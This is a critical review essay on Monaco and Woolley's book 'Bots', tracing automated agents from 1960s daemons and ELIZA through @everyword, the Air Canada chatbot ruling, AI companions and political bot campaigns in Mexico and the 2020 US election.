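# "Bots" by Nick Monaco and Samuel Woolley: automated agents in social, commercial and political life

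## The book and what it means by a bot

A bot is a computer program that carries out tasks automatically, usually online, following instructions a person ultimately set. Search engines use bots to find and index web pages, companies use them to answer customers, and political campaigns use them to remind people to vote or to fake popular support. *Bots*, by Nick Monaco and Samuel Woolley, is a short survey of these programs from the 1960s onwards. Polity published it in May 2022, in a series on digital media and society, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Monaco was then chief innovation officer and director of China research at Miburo Solutions, a company that tracked foreign influence operations online, and Woolley was an assistant professor of journalism and media at the University of Texas at Austin. Monaco now investigates cybercrime at Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit,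 according to his profile from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Woolley has since moved to the University of Pittsburgh.

Monaco and Woolley want to show how bots have changed the way people think, speak and deal with one another, drawing on a decade of their own interviews and research. The first chapter covers the history and types of bots. The next three cover social life, politics and commerce, the fifth covers artificial intelligence, and the sixth reviews academic theories of what bots are. The conclusion offers recommendations for researchers, policymakers and technologists. Ho-Chun Herbert Chang (2023), who reviewed the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, values it as a picture of bots just before large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, became common. Chang finds the theory thinner than the examples, a criticism directly relevant to the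 book's definition of a bot.

### From "robot" to "bot"

"Bot" is short for "robot", a word that dates from *Rossum's Universal Robots*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about a company that makes and sells humanlike workers without souls. Čapek took the name from his brother Josef, who had adapted it from Czech words for forced labour and the people who do it. Most people now say "robot" for a machine with a body and "bot" for software, but Monaco and Woolley keep the root meaning of something that does what people specify. A bot, for them, is a program that carries out instructions which a human ultimately defined, and they conclude, "There is always a human designer behind a bot."

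This is hard to dispute as a statement about where bots come from, but it is too broad as a definition, since a spreadsheet also carries out instructions that somebody wrote. The definition also needs to include automation, meaning that a bot runs while nobody operates it. The first two programs in Monaco and Woolley's history show how this worked in practice.

### Daemons

Both programs ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on the same computer system. Large computers of the time normally worked in batches. A user handed in a job on punched cards, and the machine ran only that job until it finished. In November 1961 Fernando Corbató and two colleagues demonstrated the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which let several people at typewriter terminals use one computer at once. Walden and Van Vleck (2011), in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, describe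 how it grew from four terminals to about thirty simultaneous jobs, with a separate directory of disk files for each registered user.

A shared disk brings chores that no single user will do, such as copying everybody's files to tape in case the disk fails. Around 1963 Corbató's group began leaving such work to programs that ran unattended in the background, and called them daemons. The newspaper columnist Richard Steinberg later wrote to Corbató about the word, and the reply appears in *The Origin of the word Daemon* (2002). Corbató had trained as a physicist, and the name came from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature in thermodynamics that tirelessly sorts fast molecules from slow ones. (Steinberg had heard that it stood for "Disk And Executive MONitor". This was news to Corbató.)

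Steinberg described the first daemon as a program that made the tape backups. The technology journalist Andrew Leonard, who wrote a history of bots in 1997, described one that endlessly scanned the computer for files that had changed since its last pass, which is information a backup program needs. According to Writer Response Theory's *Bots, Demons & Dolls* (2005), Leonard called it the "ur-bot", the ancestor of all other bots, while admitting that many programmers would scoff.

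The daemon meets Monaco and Woolley's criterion for a bot because it had human designers and no operator. But those who scoff at calling it a bot have a point. It didn't talk to anyone, and it ran on one university's computer years before the internet existed, so it doesn't fit well with the publisher's description of bots as software that performs tasks online.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, by contrast, only held conversations. The user typed a sentence at a terminal and pressed the carriage return twice, and the machine typed a reply. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created the program. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report in *ELIZA Reanimated* that they found an original printout of it in his archives and got it running again on a restored CTSS. They date the creation of ELIZA, the most famous chatbot, to the early 1960s, somewhat before the "late 1960s" that Monaco and Woolley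 give.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program produced the reply. The program scans the sentence from left to right for keywords, and a higher-ranking keyword displaces a lower-ranking one. It cuts the text at commas and full stops, so it only ever works on a single phrase or sentence. Each keyword has a list of decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting the text into numbered parts, and each template has reassembly rules for building a reply from those parts.

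Weizenbaum's worked example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third part, then produces "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure doesn't depend on what "hate" means, and it would handle "It seems that you admire me" in the same way. A stricter template, (0 YOU 1 ME), requires exactly one word between "you" and "me", so it wouldn't match "It seems you love and hate me". If the sentence contains "you" but no "me", the program works down the list to (0 YOU 0), which comes last because it matches any sentence containing "you".

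The sample conversation in the paper shows the effect. When the user types "My mother takes care of me", ELIZA responds "Who else in your family takes care of you". Later the user types "Bullies". When ELIZA finds no keyword, it either prints a generic remark or returns to something the user said earlier. Here it asks whether this has to do with the boyfriend the user mentioned near the start.

The keywords and rules were in a separate file, the script, which anyone could rewrite. There were scripts in Welsh and German. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly know nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the request has a purpose, and so supplies the understanding in the conversation.

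Chang, retelling the book's account, writes that ELIZA made users believe they were talking to a real person, and cites Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave so she could have some privacy. In Weizenbaum's first-hand account, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), the secretary had watched him build the program over a long period and knew she was talking to a machine, but still asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. It is one anecdote from the program's own author, but it suggests that people may confide in software without mistaking it for a human being. The illusion was also fragile. New users were told to pretend they were speaking to a psychiatrist, and the replies quickly got worse when they stepped out of that role.

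ELIZA also had more than one human designer. Weizenbaum wrote the program, but Edwin Taylor of MIT's Education Research Center wrote a script for a later version that quizzed students on how to synchronise clocks in New York and San Francisco. That version could also calculate, and would ask whether to treat a ball as a sphere before working out its area. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds in *Inventing ELIZA* that it was a sophisticated platform, though people now remember it only as a pattern-matching therapist. There was a person behind every part of ELIZA, as Monaco and Woolley's line requires, but often a different person for each part.

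### Kinds of bot

The book's classification of bots builds on *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018), which collected the things that scholars, journalists and officials had been calling bots and identified six families.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web robots (crawlers and scrapers) | Scripts that download and index web pages in bulk | Polybot, an early crawler |
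| Chatbots | Programs that converse with people in text or speech | Apple's Siri |
| Spambots | Computers under the control of malware, and scripts that mass-post junk comments | Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam email |
| Social bots | Programs that post content and interact with people on social media | Accounts that smeared a candidate on Twitter in a 2010 Massachusetts election |
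| Sockpuppets and trolls | False identities, mostly under manual control | The paid bloggers of Russia's Internet Research Agency |
| Cyborgs and hybrid accounts | Accounts that mix automation with human control | Real profiles that supporters volunteered for automation in the 2017 UK election |

Not all of Gorwa and Guilbeault's six classes are bots by Monaco and Woolley's definition. A person usually runs a sockpuppet account, and Gorwa and Guilbeault include sockpuppets because so much commentary on "Russian bots" groups them with automated accounts. Cyborgs are harder to classify, since nobody has fixed how much automation makes a user a cyborg. Chang lists the types in the book as social bots, chatbots, spambots, crawlers and colonies of bots, so four of the six classes appear in that list more or less directly.

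The term "social bot" needs the most care. Gorwa and Guilbeault found two senses in use. Security researchers wrote "socialbot", as one word, for an automated account that uses a made-up identity to infiltrate a network of real users. Social scientists wrote "social bot", as two words, for a program that produces content and interacts with people on social media, often adding that it mimics a human. Monaco and Woolley define the term more broadly, as any bot designed to interact directly with human users, whether or not it is on a social network and whether or not it hides what it is. By this definition, ELIZA is a social bot, and so is a customer-service chatbot that introduces itself as one. The broad definition suits a book about communication, and Chang reports that Monaco and Woolley want people to study bots as "a whole new form of media". They do not use it consistently, however, since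 on the first page of chapter 1 they describe social bots as programs "posing as humans" on sites such as Twitter and Facebook.

Security and hosting companies have estimated that bots generate more than half of all web traffic, and writers on political manipulation often open with this figure. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that these bots are mostly crawlers and similar programs, which never interact with voters. A law against "bots" in general would also confuse different kinds of program, banning appointment-booking chatbots along with fake supporters.

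### Bots and algorithms

Chang's main objection is that the book never says where the boundary lies between a bot and an algorithm, that is, any step-by-step procedure a computer follows. For example, people designed the formula that decides which posts appear at the top of a social media feed, it runs without an operator, and it affects what millions of users see. If a bot is anything that automatically carries out instructions set by humans, it is hard to say why this formula should not count as one. Chang thinks the distinction matters because bots and algorithms both have a record of distorting public opinion.

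He finds that the book implicitly defines a bot as something with a social role, and an AI model as a tool the bot uses to play that role. This distinction handles the feed-ranking formula reasonably well, but it also excludes Corbató's daemon and every web crawler, none of which has a social role in any ordinary sense.

Chang's other complaint, that the examples sometimes read as a "loosely connected, nonexhaustive list", follows from the first. A scraper deals only with the person who runs it, while a spambot deals with an entire community, and the reader does not learn what they share besides being called bots. Chang would have sorted bots by what they do, whether they act in public or in private, and what form they take.

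Leonard had the same trouble a generation earlier. In *Review:Bots*, a 1999 review on the technology site Slashdot, Stern complained that Leonard had stretched the word to fill a book, applying it to early backup software, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word and the monster in the 1970s computer game *Hunt the Wumpus*. Leonard replied in the comments that the criticism was "well taken" and that defining a bot had been the hardest thing to work out.

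Monaco and Woolley offer a partial reply in their first chapter, where they warn that there is no universally accepted definition of a bot and that bot designers themselves often disagree. This is true, and Gorwa and Guilbeault's survey supports it, but it is a weak defence because an author can still adopt a working definition. Gorwa and Guilbeault declined to define bots and instead proposed three questions to ask of any supposed bot: how it works, what it can do, and what people use it for. They were also willing to separate types of program for a given purpose, arguing that if the worry is deception, programs with no direct public interaction, such as scrapers, belong in a different category. Monaco and Woolley could have done something similar in a paragraph. The lack of a working definition does little harm to their chapters on chatbots and fake accounts, which are bots by anyone's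 definition, but it does more harm to any general claim about what bots do to society.

### Sorting bots from data

All of these schemes are typologies, in which a researcher chooses the categories first and then assigns cases to them. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, July 2026) instead derived its categories from the bots' behaviour. Reddit is a discussion site made up of thousands of topical communities, and its users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated accounts. Two public websites tally these votes. The researchers retrieved the full posting history of every account with at least ten votes, a total of 3,389 bots. They left Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, out of most of the analysis because it had posted more than 600 million comments.

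They began with 33 measurements per bot and kept the 23 that carried most of the information. Some concern timing, such as how evenly a bot posts around the clock. Others record how many communities it posts in, whether users summon it by name or command, and how varied its vocabulary is. Thirteen give the share of its posts on each of 13 broad topics. They then used a clustering procedure, which groups bots with similar measurements, to sort the bots into 18 types. Several types are defined by subject, such as Technology and Programming, Gaming, and Politics and Public Affairs, and others by behaviour, such as responding only when a user triggers them. Four are associated with governance, moderation and utility work. The Conversational type includes programs built on GPT-2, an early language model, that imitated Reddit users and posted to one another. Most of the types had appeared by 2016,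 and all still existed in 2026.

The result depends more on human judgement than you would expect from the method. The researchers grouped the topics by hand, named the clusters themselves, and chose 18 clusters partly because that number was the easiest to interpret. The clusters are not clearly separated, scoring 0.245 out of a maximum of 1 on the researchers' measure of separation. Many of the types turned out to be topics, which is unsurprising because 13 of the 23 measurements were about topic.

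The taxonomy covers only part of the book's subject. Nearly all of its accounts would fall under Monaco and Woolley's "social bot", though they vary widely. Crawlers and daemons cannot appear because they post nothing, and the researchers warn that covert accounts are largely missing too, because users seldom recognise them and their owners may delete them quickly. The method also cannot settle Chang's question about algorithms, because it starts from accounts that Reddit users had already decided to call bots. Users' judgement is a criterion of a kind, which would include ELIZA but exclude the 1963 daemon, and it is close to Chang's own remark that bots are special because people see them as agents.

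## Creative and commercial bots: @everyword and Air Canada's chatbot

### @everyword

Monaco and Woolley open their chapter on social life with @everyword, an obviously automated Twitter account built by the poet and programmer Allison Parrish. From 2007 to 2014, it posted one English word every thirty minutes, in alphabetical order. Monaco and Woolley report that it posted 109,157 words and had over 100,000 followers, who regularly liked, reposted and commented on its posts.

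The program was simple. According to Gawker's *One Man's Quest to Tweet Every Word in the English Language*, it posted the next word on a list every half hour. Parrish told Gawker that the project began as "kind of a snarky stunt", a parody of how wordy Twitter seemed to her when the site was just over a year old. The NEXT, an online museum of digital literature, lists John F. Simon's *Every Icon* as a second inspiration. The software in that 1990s artwork works through every possible pattern of black and white squares on a grid. Parrish also wondered what happens when a single word appears among the other posts in somebody's feed.

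A bot on this schedule posts 48 words a day, so 109,157 words should take 2,274 days, or just under six and a quarter years. Softpedia's *Twitter Experiment everyword Finishes Job After Seven Years* dates the first word, "A", to 30 November 2007 and "zymurgy" to 7 June 2014, 2,381 days later. The bot must therefore have missed about three and a half months of posts, presumably during breakdowns. Gawker puts the list at 109,229 words, slightly more than the book does, and P-DPA's *@everyword*, an entry in an archive of experimental publishing, gives the same number of tweets. The P-DPA entry adds that the day after "zymurgy" the bot started again at "éclair" and ran on to "étui". Softpedia presumed a programming error, but many programs sort accented letters after z, so the bot may have been finishing its list.

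Monaco and Woolley wrongly say that Parrish built the bot to tweet each word from the Oxford English Dictionary (OED). She found the word list online and later forgot where. The Electronic Literature Directory's *@everyword* quotes her as saying, "It's not the OED". Neowin's *@everyword completes tweeting the entire dictionary* reports that she told the Guardian the same thing, and Monaco and Woolley cite the Guardian's coverage of the bot. The size of the list is also evidence against the OED, which Gawker put at more than 170,000 words, enough for nearly ten years of posts. The error is small, but it obscures part of the project's point. When annoyed users complained that the list was incomplete, Parrish replied that this was partly the point, because she saw no reason why a dictionary publisher should decide what counts as a word.

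Followers found their own uses for the words. "Sex" was the most popular, with over 2,000 reposts, followed by "weed". As the bot neared the end of the alphabet, some users speculated, half seriously, that Twitter would end with it, according to e-flux's *Digging and Sinking and Drifting*. In a doctoral thesis, Plummer-Fernandez (2019) shows how users combined the bot's separate tweets of "bush", "did", "nine" and "eleven" to spread a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks. Parrish had designed none of this, and Monaco and Woolley take from her the general point that bots often do things their makers never intended, because other people and programs act on them.

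### Parrish's four-part description

Monaco and Woolley also borrow Parrish's description of bots as procedural, uncreative and data-driven, and as graffiti. It comes from *Bots: A definition and some historical threads*, a 2016 essay she wrote for a workshop that Woolley led at the research institute Data & Society.

A procedural bot generates its content from fixed rules, without human intervention. Parrish traces the practice back to John Clark's Eureka Machine of 1845, a cabinet that produced random lines of Latin verse. "Uncreative" is the poet Kenneth Goldsmith's term for writing that rearranges existing text to bring out something new in it. Parrish's example is @VeryOldTweets, which reposted tweets from 2006 and so showed how much tweets had changed. She calls bots "data-driven" because they work through far more text than earlier procedural writers could. For example, @pentametron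 searched Twitter for posts that happened to be in iambic pentameter and paired them into rhyming couplets. She calls bots "graffiti" because they intervene in a public space, which she thinks best distinguishes them from other poetry. @wowwwrude, for instance, occasionally replied "wow rude" to its followers' posts.

@everyword is plainly procedural, uncreative and a kind of graffiti. It is data-driven only in a weak sense, since the program did nothing with its long list except read the next line.

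Parrish was writing as an artist about the kind of bots she and her friends made. Monaco and Woolley apply her description to social bots in general, where it fits less well. One of their examples is a bank's customer-service chatbot, which is unlike graffiti because it runs on the bank's own website and answers people who came there to ask something. The book also defines social bots by their interaction with users, but none of the four features requires a bot to respond to anyone.

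Her essay also warns that when text looks automatic, its author seems less responsible for it. This matters more for commercial bots than for poetry. She quotes the writer Leonard Richardson, who compared botmakers to ventriloquists and said they could not expect to escape trouble by pleading "That wasn't me, it was the dummy!"

### Why people treat bots as persons

Monaco and Woolley think people personify bots mainly because bots communicate with them directly. Botmakers give their programs names and short descriptions, and on sites such as Twitter and Reddit they often add a profile picture and a particular way of speaking. The bot's automatic replies also encourage people to treat it as if it were somewhat sentient, though Monaco and Woolley add that it is not.

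This is plausible, but @everyword is an awkward example. The account had a name and a profile, but it never interacted with other users and followed only 12 accounts, most of them similar bots, according to *The end of an era*, a post by the copywriting firm Stratton Craig. Automatic replies therefore cannot explain its popularity. Its followers seem to have enjoyed it as a joke or a countdown, which they could do without imagining a personality behind the words.

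A bot from the same Data & Society workshop did reply to people, and it complicates the explanation in a different way. In *Our friends, the bots?*, Lloyd (2016) describes adding a bot called "almosthuman" to a group chat among people in related lines of work. It used a Markov chain, which builds a sentence by choosing each next word according to which words followed the previous ones in the group's old messages. It posted at least once every 15 messages and answered anyone who mentioned it by name. The group liked it and sometimes asked for its advice. Yet Lloyd suggested calling it "a charming alien" because it did not seem like a person or an animal. One member compared it to a parrot, and another coined the word "textomorphic" for something made of the group's own writing.

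This evidence comes from one bot in one friendly group, and the bot's maker reported it. Still, the bot had a name, a voice and automatic replies, and the members formed a relationship with it without seeing it as human. Similarly, Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with what she knew was a program. Monaco and Woolley's explanation accounts better for why people respond socially to bots than for why they would attribute a human personality to one.

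Monaco and Woolley also suggest that bots are "(arguably) partially human", because people build them and they carry their builders' values. But tax forms are also made by people and carry their makers' values. A bot's origin doesn't explain how it appears to someone who has never heard of its maker.

### Tools or a new form of media

The chapter's larger claim, that bots are a form of media, comes from Woolley's 2017 essay for the news site Quartz, *Bots aren’t just service tools—they’re a whole new form of media*. He defines media as structures and systems that channel information. Facebook and Twitter count because they carry messages between people. Bots carry messages within those sites too, but Woolley calls them "adaptive" media because a programmer can make a bot adjust to the community it is in, while a profile picture or a like button stays much the same.

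In the book, Monaco and Woolley attribute this claim to "some scholars" and cite only Woolley's essay for it. They support it with Philip Howard and Malcolm Parks's definition of social media, which includes the technical infrastructure, the content, and the people and organisations that produce and use both. If a medium includes all of these, a bot's audience is part of the bot, and a researcher has to study the audience as well as the code.

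Woolley also writes in the Quartz essay that bots are "just tools, conduits for human communication", and that their value depends on how people use them. A bot can be both a tool and a medium, as a telephone is. Anyone who thinks of @everyword as a tool will focus on what Parrish wanted to do with it, which was to make fun of Twitter. Thinking of it as a medium brings in the followers who turned its words into a political slogan, which is useful because a bot's effects often depend on people who had no part in making it.

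The word "new" is harder to defend. Woolley's contrast between fixed websites and adaptive bots leaves out the ranking formulas that were already changing what each user saw, which raises Chang's question about bots and algorithms again. His examples of bots at work also include the fake Twitter accounts that the political scientist Kevin Munger used to ask people to stop posting racist language. Woolley acknowledges that Munger operated these accounts by hand, so they were not bots.

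Woolley's hopes for the medium have held up less well than his description of it. He imagined bots that would moderate arguments and supply information "without bias", like the neutral counsellors in Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*. Five years later, he and Monaco wrote that bots carry their builders' values and that even routine bots can do harm, often to minority communities. The later view is better because somebody has to decide what a moderating bot treats as true or as abuse, and that person's judgement goes into the code.

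### Journalism, dating and business

Most of the book's examples of social and commercial bots do more routine work than @everyword. Chang reports that the chapter on social life covers programs that write routine news stories about sport and finance, and others that con artists use to automate messages to their targets. Elsewhere, Monaco and Woolley mention bots that lure lonely people onto dating sites. They add that a program does not need human intelligence to have social influence, which applies to all these cases, since even a fraudster's script only has to keep a conversation going until the victim pays.

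Chapter 4 covers finance, customer service and marketing. Chang says it is shorter than the political chapter and focuses on customer support, both for consumers and between companies, and on how bots speed up transactions and the flow of information. He would have liked more on bots that don't use text, such as programs that negotiate with one another.

In the first chapter, Monaco and Woolley write that bots on the stock market make split-second trading decisions and "now manage over 60 percent of all investment funds", citing a 2019 article by Kolakowski. Figures in *The rise of the financial machines*, which The Economist published in October 2019, suggest that this claim is far too broad. In that article, 60% is the computer-run share of institutional equity assets, meaning shares that professional managers hold. Computer-run funds held 35% of the whole American stock market. Neither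 figure covers bonds, property or other countries.

The composition of that 60% is a bigger problem. The Economist's longer briefing, *The stockmarket is now run by computers, algorithms and passive managers*, breaks down the $18 trillion to $19 trillion of American shares under professional management.

| Who or what ran the money, 2019 | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | About half | $9 trillion |
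| Other quantitative managers | 10–15% | $2 trillion |
| Human managers | 35–40% | $7–8 trillion |

An index fund buys a basket of shares to match the market and then mostly holds it. It follows rules, so it might count as a bot under the book's broad definition, but it doesn't make split-second decisions. Funds that use algorithms to try to pick winning shares were a small part of the total. Monaco and Woolley would have had stronger evidence for a claim about trading itself, since the briefing cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that algorithms executed 80% of ordinary share trades without human input.

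### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A dispute over an Air Canada ticket shows what can happen when a customer-service bot gives wrong information. On 11 November 2022, about six months after the book came out and shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight to Toronto after a grandmother died. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a relative's death. Hong and Foster recount in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* that the chatbot said customers could apply before the flight or within 90 days after it, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for the discount on 17 November.

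Air Canada refused because it did not accept applications after travel. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the bot had linked to the bereavement page. A representative said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt claimed C$880 from the airline, the difference between the two fares, at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

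The airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, wording that news reports usually attribute to the airline. He called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that Air Canada had not explained why it believed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) picked out this passage as one of the two most important in the decision.

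Rivers ruled for Moffatt on 14 February 2024, in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. He wrote that the chatbot was interactive but "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for what was on its website. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation* gives the damages as C$650.88 and the total with interest and fees as C$812.02.

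The case supports Monaco and Woolley's insistence that there are people behind a bot. It also bears on personification. Moffatt did not need to think of the chatbot as a person to rely on it, just as a customer can rely on a printed timetable. If Rivers read the airline's argument correctly, it was the airline that treated the program as somebody else, much like the ventriloquist in Richardson's comparison.

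### From replies to companionship

People write many more social bots now than when the book's examples were new. At a workshop in Bielefeld in June 2025, the researcher Christian Grimme reported that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had about 40,000 repositories (project folders) for social bots by 2020 and about 145,000 by 2025. Few used AI in 2020, but many used large language models by 2025. Bots for the messaging app Telegram were the most common in both years and grew fastest, while development for Twitter, now X, stagnated (notes on the talk in Bruns, *Detecting New Types of Social Bots*, 2025).

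These are counts of published code, so they are a poor measure of how many bots are running, since one repository may be used by thousands of accounts or by none. They also don't measure personification, which means giving a bot a personality while knowing that it is a bot. Grimme described bots that leave the other party unsure whether a human is behind an account, but a user fooled by such a bot is mistaken about what it is, and so isn't personifying it.

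Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users also had human company. Almost half of the Austral companion users rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was medium. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social ties to AI.

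Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the use or followed from it. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), a study in *Psychological Science* followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and that people who then used them more tended to become lonelier. The researchers accounted for events such as break-ups and house moves, but without an experiment they could not rule out every other cause.

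The Gallup figures show that many young people will call a program a companion, which goes well beyond anything @everyword's followers did, but they don't show that these users think of it as a person. Gallup's researchers warn against comparing the ratings directly with those for human friendships, because young people may expect different things from each. A respondent who rates a chatbot highly may mean only that it is good company for a chatbot. The survey also can't show whether names, profiles and manner of speaking are what attract people, as Monaco and Woolley propose. Testing that would require giving some users a chatbot with a name and a face, and others the same chatbot without them.

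## Political bots: Mexico in 2014 and the United States in 2020

A political bot is a social bot used for political ends, openly or covertly. Unlike companion chatbots, which people choose to talk to, the political bots in chapter 3 of *Bots* mostly reach people who never asked for them, often through accounts made to look human. Monaco and Woolley had both studied political bots for years before they wrote the book.

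Woolley worked on computational propaganda, the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to spread misleading political material over social media. For *Automating Power* (2016), he collected news reports about political bots from around the world and recorded what the bots could do and how people had used them. The reports gave an early global picture, but a data set built from news articles also includes journalists' mistakes about which accounts were bots. In *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020), a review of the research, he describes "manufacturing consensus", in which bots inflate a candidate's online following and the media then treat the popularity as real. Monaco's research dealt more with intimidation. He and a co-author spent over two years studying state-sponsored trolling, in which governments organise online attacks on journalists, opposition politicians and activists.

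### Four tactics

Chang reports that the chapter draws on Russia, Taiwan, Mexico and Bahrain, and lists four tactics for manipulating public opinion: dampening, hashtag poisoning, denial-of-service attacks and harassment. In *Mexican Botnet Dirty Wars* (2015), a talk at a hacker camp in Germany, the writer Erin Gallagher described bots on Mexican Twitter that illustrate several of these tactics well.

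Dampening means amplifying some messages so that they drown out others. Twitter showed its users a short list of trending topics, which its software chose partly by how many accounts were suddenly posting about a subject. Someone with thousands of automated accounts could make them all post an unrelated phrase at once, which put the phrase on the list and moved the topic they wanted to hide further down. In February 2015, police in Acapulco attacked a peaceful protest by a teachers' union, and pictures of the injuries spread widely. According to Vice's *How Mexican Twitter Bots Shut Down Dissent*, Gallagher said that bots responded by promoting two invented trends, "I'm a lover of" and "Where do I sign for". #Acapulco fell to tenth place and then off the list. Fewer people would then have come across the posts about the protest, although nobody had deleted them.

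Anyone can add a hashtag, a word or phrase marked with #, to a post so that others can find everything on the same subject. In hashtag poisoning, bots add the hashtag to junk or abuse until people searching for it find little else. This happened to #SobrinaEPN ("EPN's niece"), which Mexicans used to complain that a niece of President Enrique Peña Nieto had got a well-paid job at the state oil company. Gallagher thought the repetitive posts also set off Twitter's spam filter, which removed the hashtag from the trending list. She inferred this from outside the company, and Twitter did not respond to Vice's request for comment.

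In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many computers, often ones that malware has taken over, send a web server so many requests that it can't answer its real visitors. Because the requests come from many addresses, blocking one does little good. An attacker might use this against a newspaper or an election office on polling day. The programs that send the requests interact with a machine and not with people, so they fall outside Monaco and Woolley's definition of a social bot, although they can silence a speaker as effectively as social bots can.

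Bots used for harassment send threats or insults to a particular person, and they can make one operator look like a crowd. Alberto Escorcia, a Mexican activist who documented pro-government bots, says in FairPlanet's *Alberto Escorcia about the political manipulations of social networks in Mexico* that bots threatened him after a protest on the day Peña Nieto took office in December 2012. He was also warned that a local authority wanted to arrest him, and he left the city for almost a month.

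Gallagher made her own list of what bots did in Mexico: hashtag spamming, artificial trends, smear campaigns, death threats and political propaganda. Most of these are also on the book's list under other names. Her list doesn't include denial-of-service attacks, presumably because she was watching Twitter.

### The flooding of #RompeElMiedo

#RompeElMiedo ("break the fear") was the hashtag of a network of journalists, activists and human rights defenders who used it to document abuses during protests. In December 2014 a large and peaceful march took place in Mexico City over the disappearance of 43 students from Ayotzinapa. Towards the end, an anonymous user posted a map under the hashtag with one area marked in red. A copy of the post on Motherboard, Vice's technology site, opens with the time, 19:25, and warns in Spanish that the red zone is full of riot police and that people should avoid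 it. (The copy carries the date 2 December, while the protest's name, 1DMX, suggests 1 December, so the date may reflect another time zone.) Gallagher described the map as a warning to help protesters leave safely.

Bots began filling the hashtag with spam 20 to 30 minutes later, between about 19:45 and 19:55. Anyone who searched for #RompeElMiedo after that had to find the map among the spam. Gallagher said that arbitrary arrests began shortly afterwards and that the police beat activists and protesters.

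This order of events does not prove that the bots led to the arrests. That would take evidence that protesters looked for the warning, missed it because of the spam, and then walked into the police. The map had also been up for at least 20 minutes by then, so some people had probably seen it already, and the police may have planned to make arrests whatever anyone posted. Gallagher conceded that the victims might "still have been beaten" if they had received the notifications. Her narrower claim, that the spam put people in danger by cutting them off from the hashtag, is easier to defend because a safety warning is useful only if people can find it in time.

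It is also unclear who ran the accounts. Gallagher put the number of automated accounts working against protesters and critics at more than 75,000. Mexicans called them Peñabots, after the president whose 2012 campaign they had promoted. Motherboard's *The protest Mexico's pro-government Twitter bots couldn't silence* argues that the accounts that attacked critics during that campaign were also active after the Ayotzinapa kidnappings, or were "at least the same bots bought on contract". Bots bought on contract may work for anyone who pays. In *#ElectionWatch* (2018), DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, traced a network of bots to Carlos Merlo, who called himself Mexico's "king of fake news". Before the 2018 presidential election, these bots pushed hashtags attacking every side, apparently for local political groups that had paid for them. This was four years after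 the march, so it doesn't identify the accounts in #RompeElMiedo, but it is a good reason not to assume that an account that spams a protest belongs to the government.

Some of the accounts may not have been bots. openDemocracy's *Mexico's misinformation wars* reports that a repentant operator told Escorcia she had earned 50,000 pesos an hour running up to 150 accounts against #YaMeCanse ("I've had enough"), another hashtag of the Ayotzinapa protests. A person with that many accounts probably needs some automation, which would make them cyborgs in the book's classification, but the story rests on one confession. The protesters responded to the flood by switching to #YaMeCanse2, then #YaMeCanse3, and eventually reached #YaMeCanse33. Renumbering can keep a long-running protest going, but it would have helped less with the map, since people already in the street would have had to learn the new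 hashtag within minutes.

### The 2020 election

Monaco and Woolley open the book with the 2020 American presidential election, in which, they write, covert social bots were starting to use AI to evade the platforms' security teams and target voters. Their evidence is a leading bot-detection expert's statement that the bots of 2016 were easy to spot but that "We are not able to detect bots that use AI". This shows that researchers could not rule such accounts out, but it is much weaker evidence that there were many of them or that they affected anyone, because an expert who can't tell these bots from people has no way to count them.

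Their other example from 2020 was a Facebook Messenger chatbot that encouraged people to vote and would say it was not human if asked. Joe Biden's campaign worked on it with the company amplify.ai, whose bots helped the campaign reach over 240,000 voters in fourteen states during the last three weeks. Some of these people would have voted anyway, so measuring the chatbot's effect would require a comparable group that it had not contacted.

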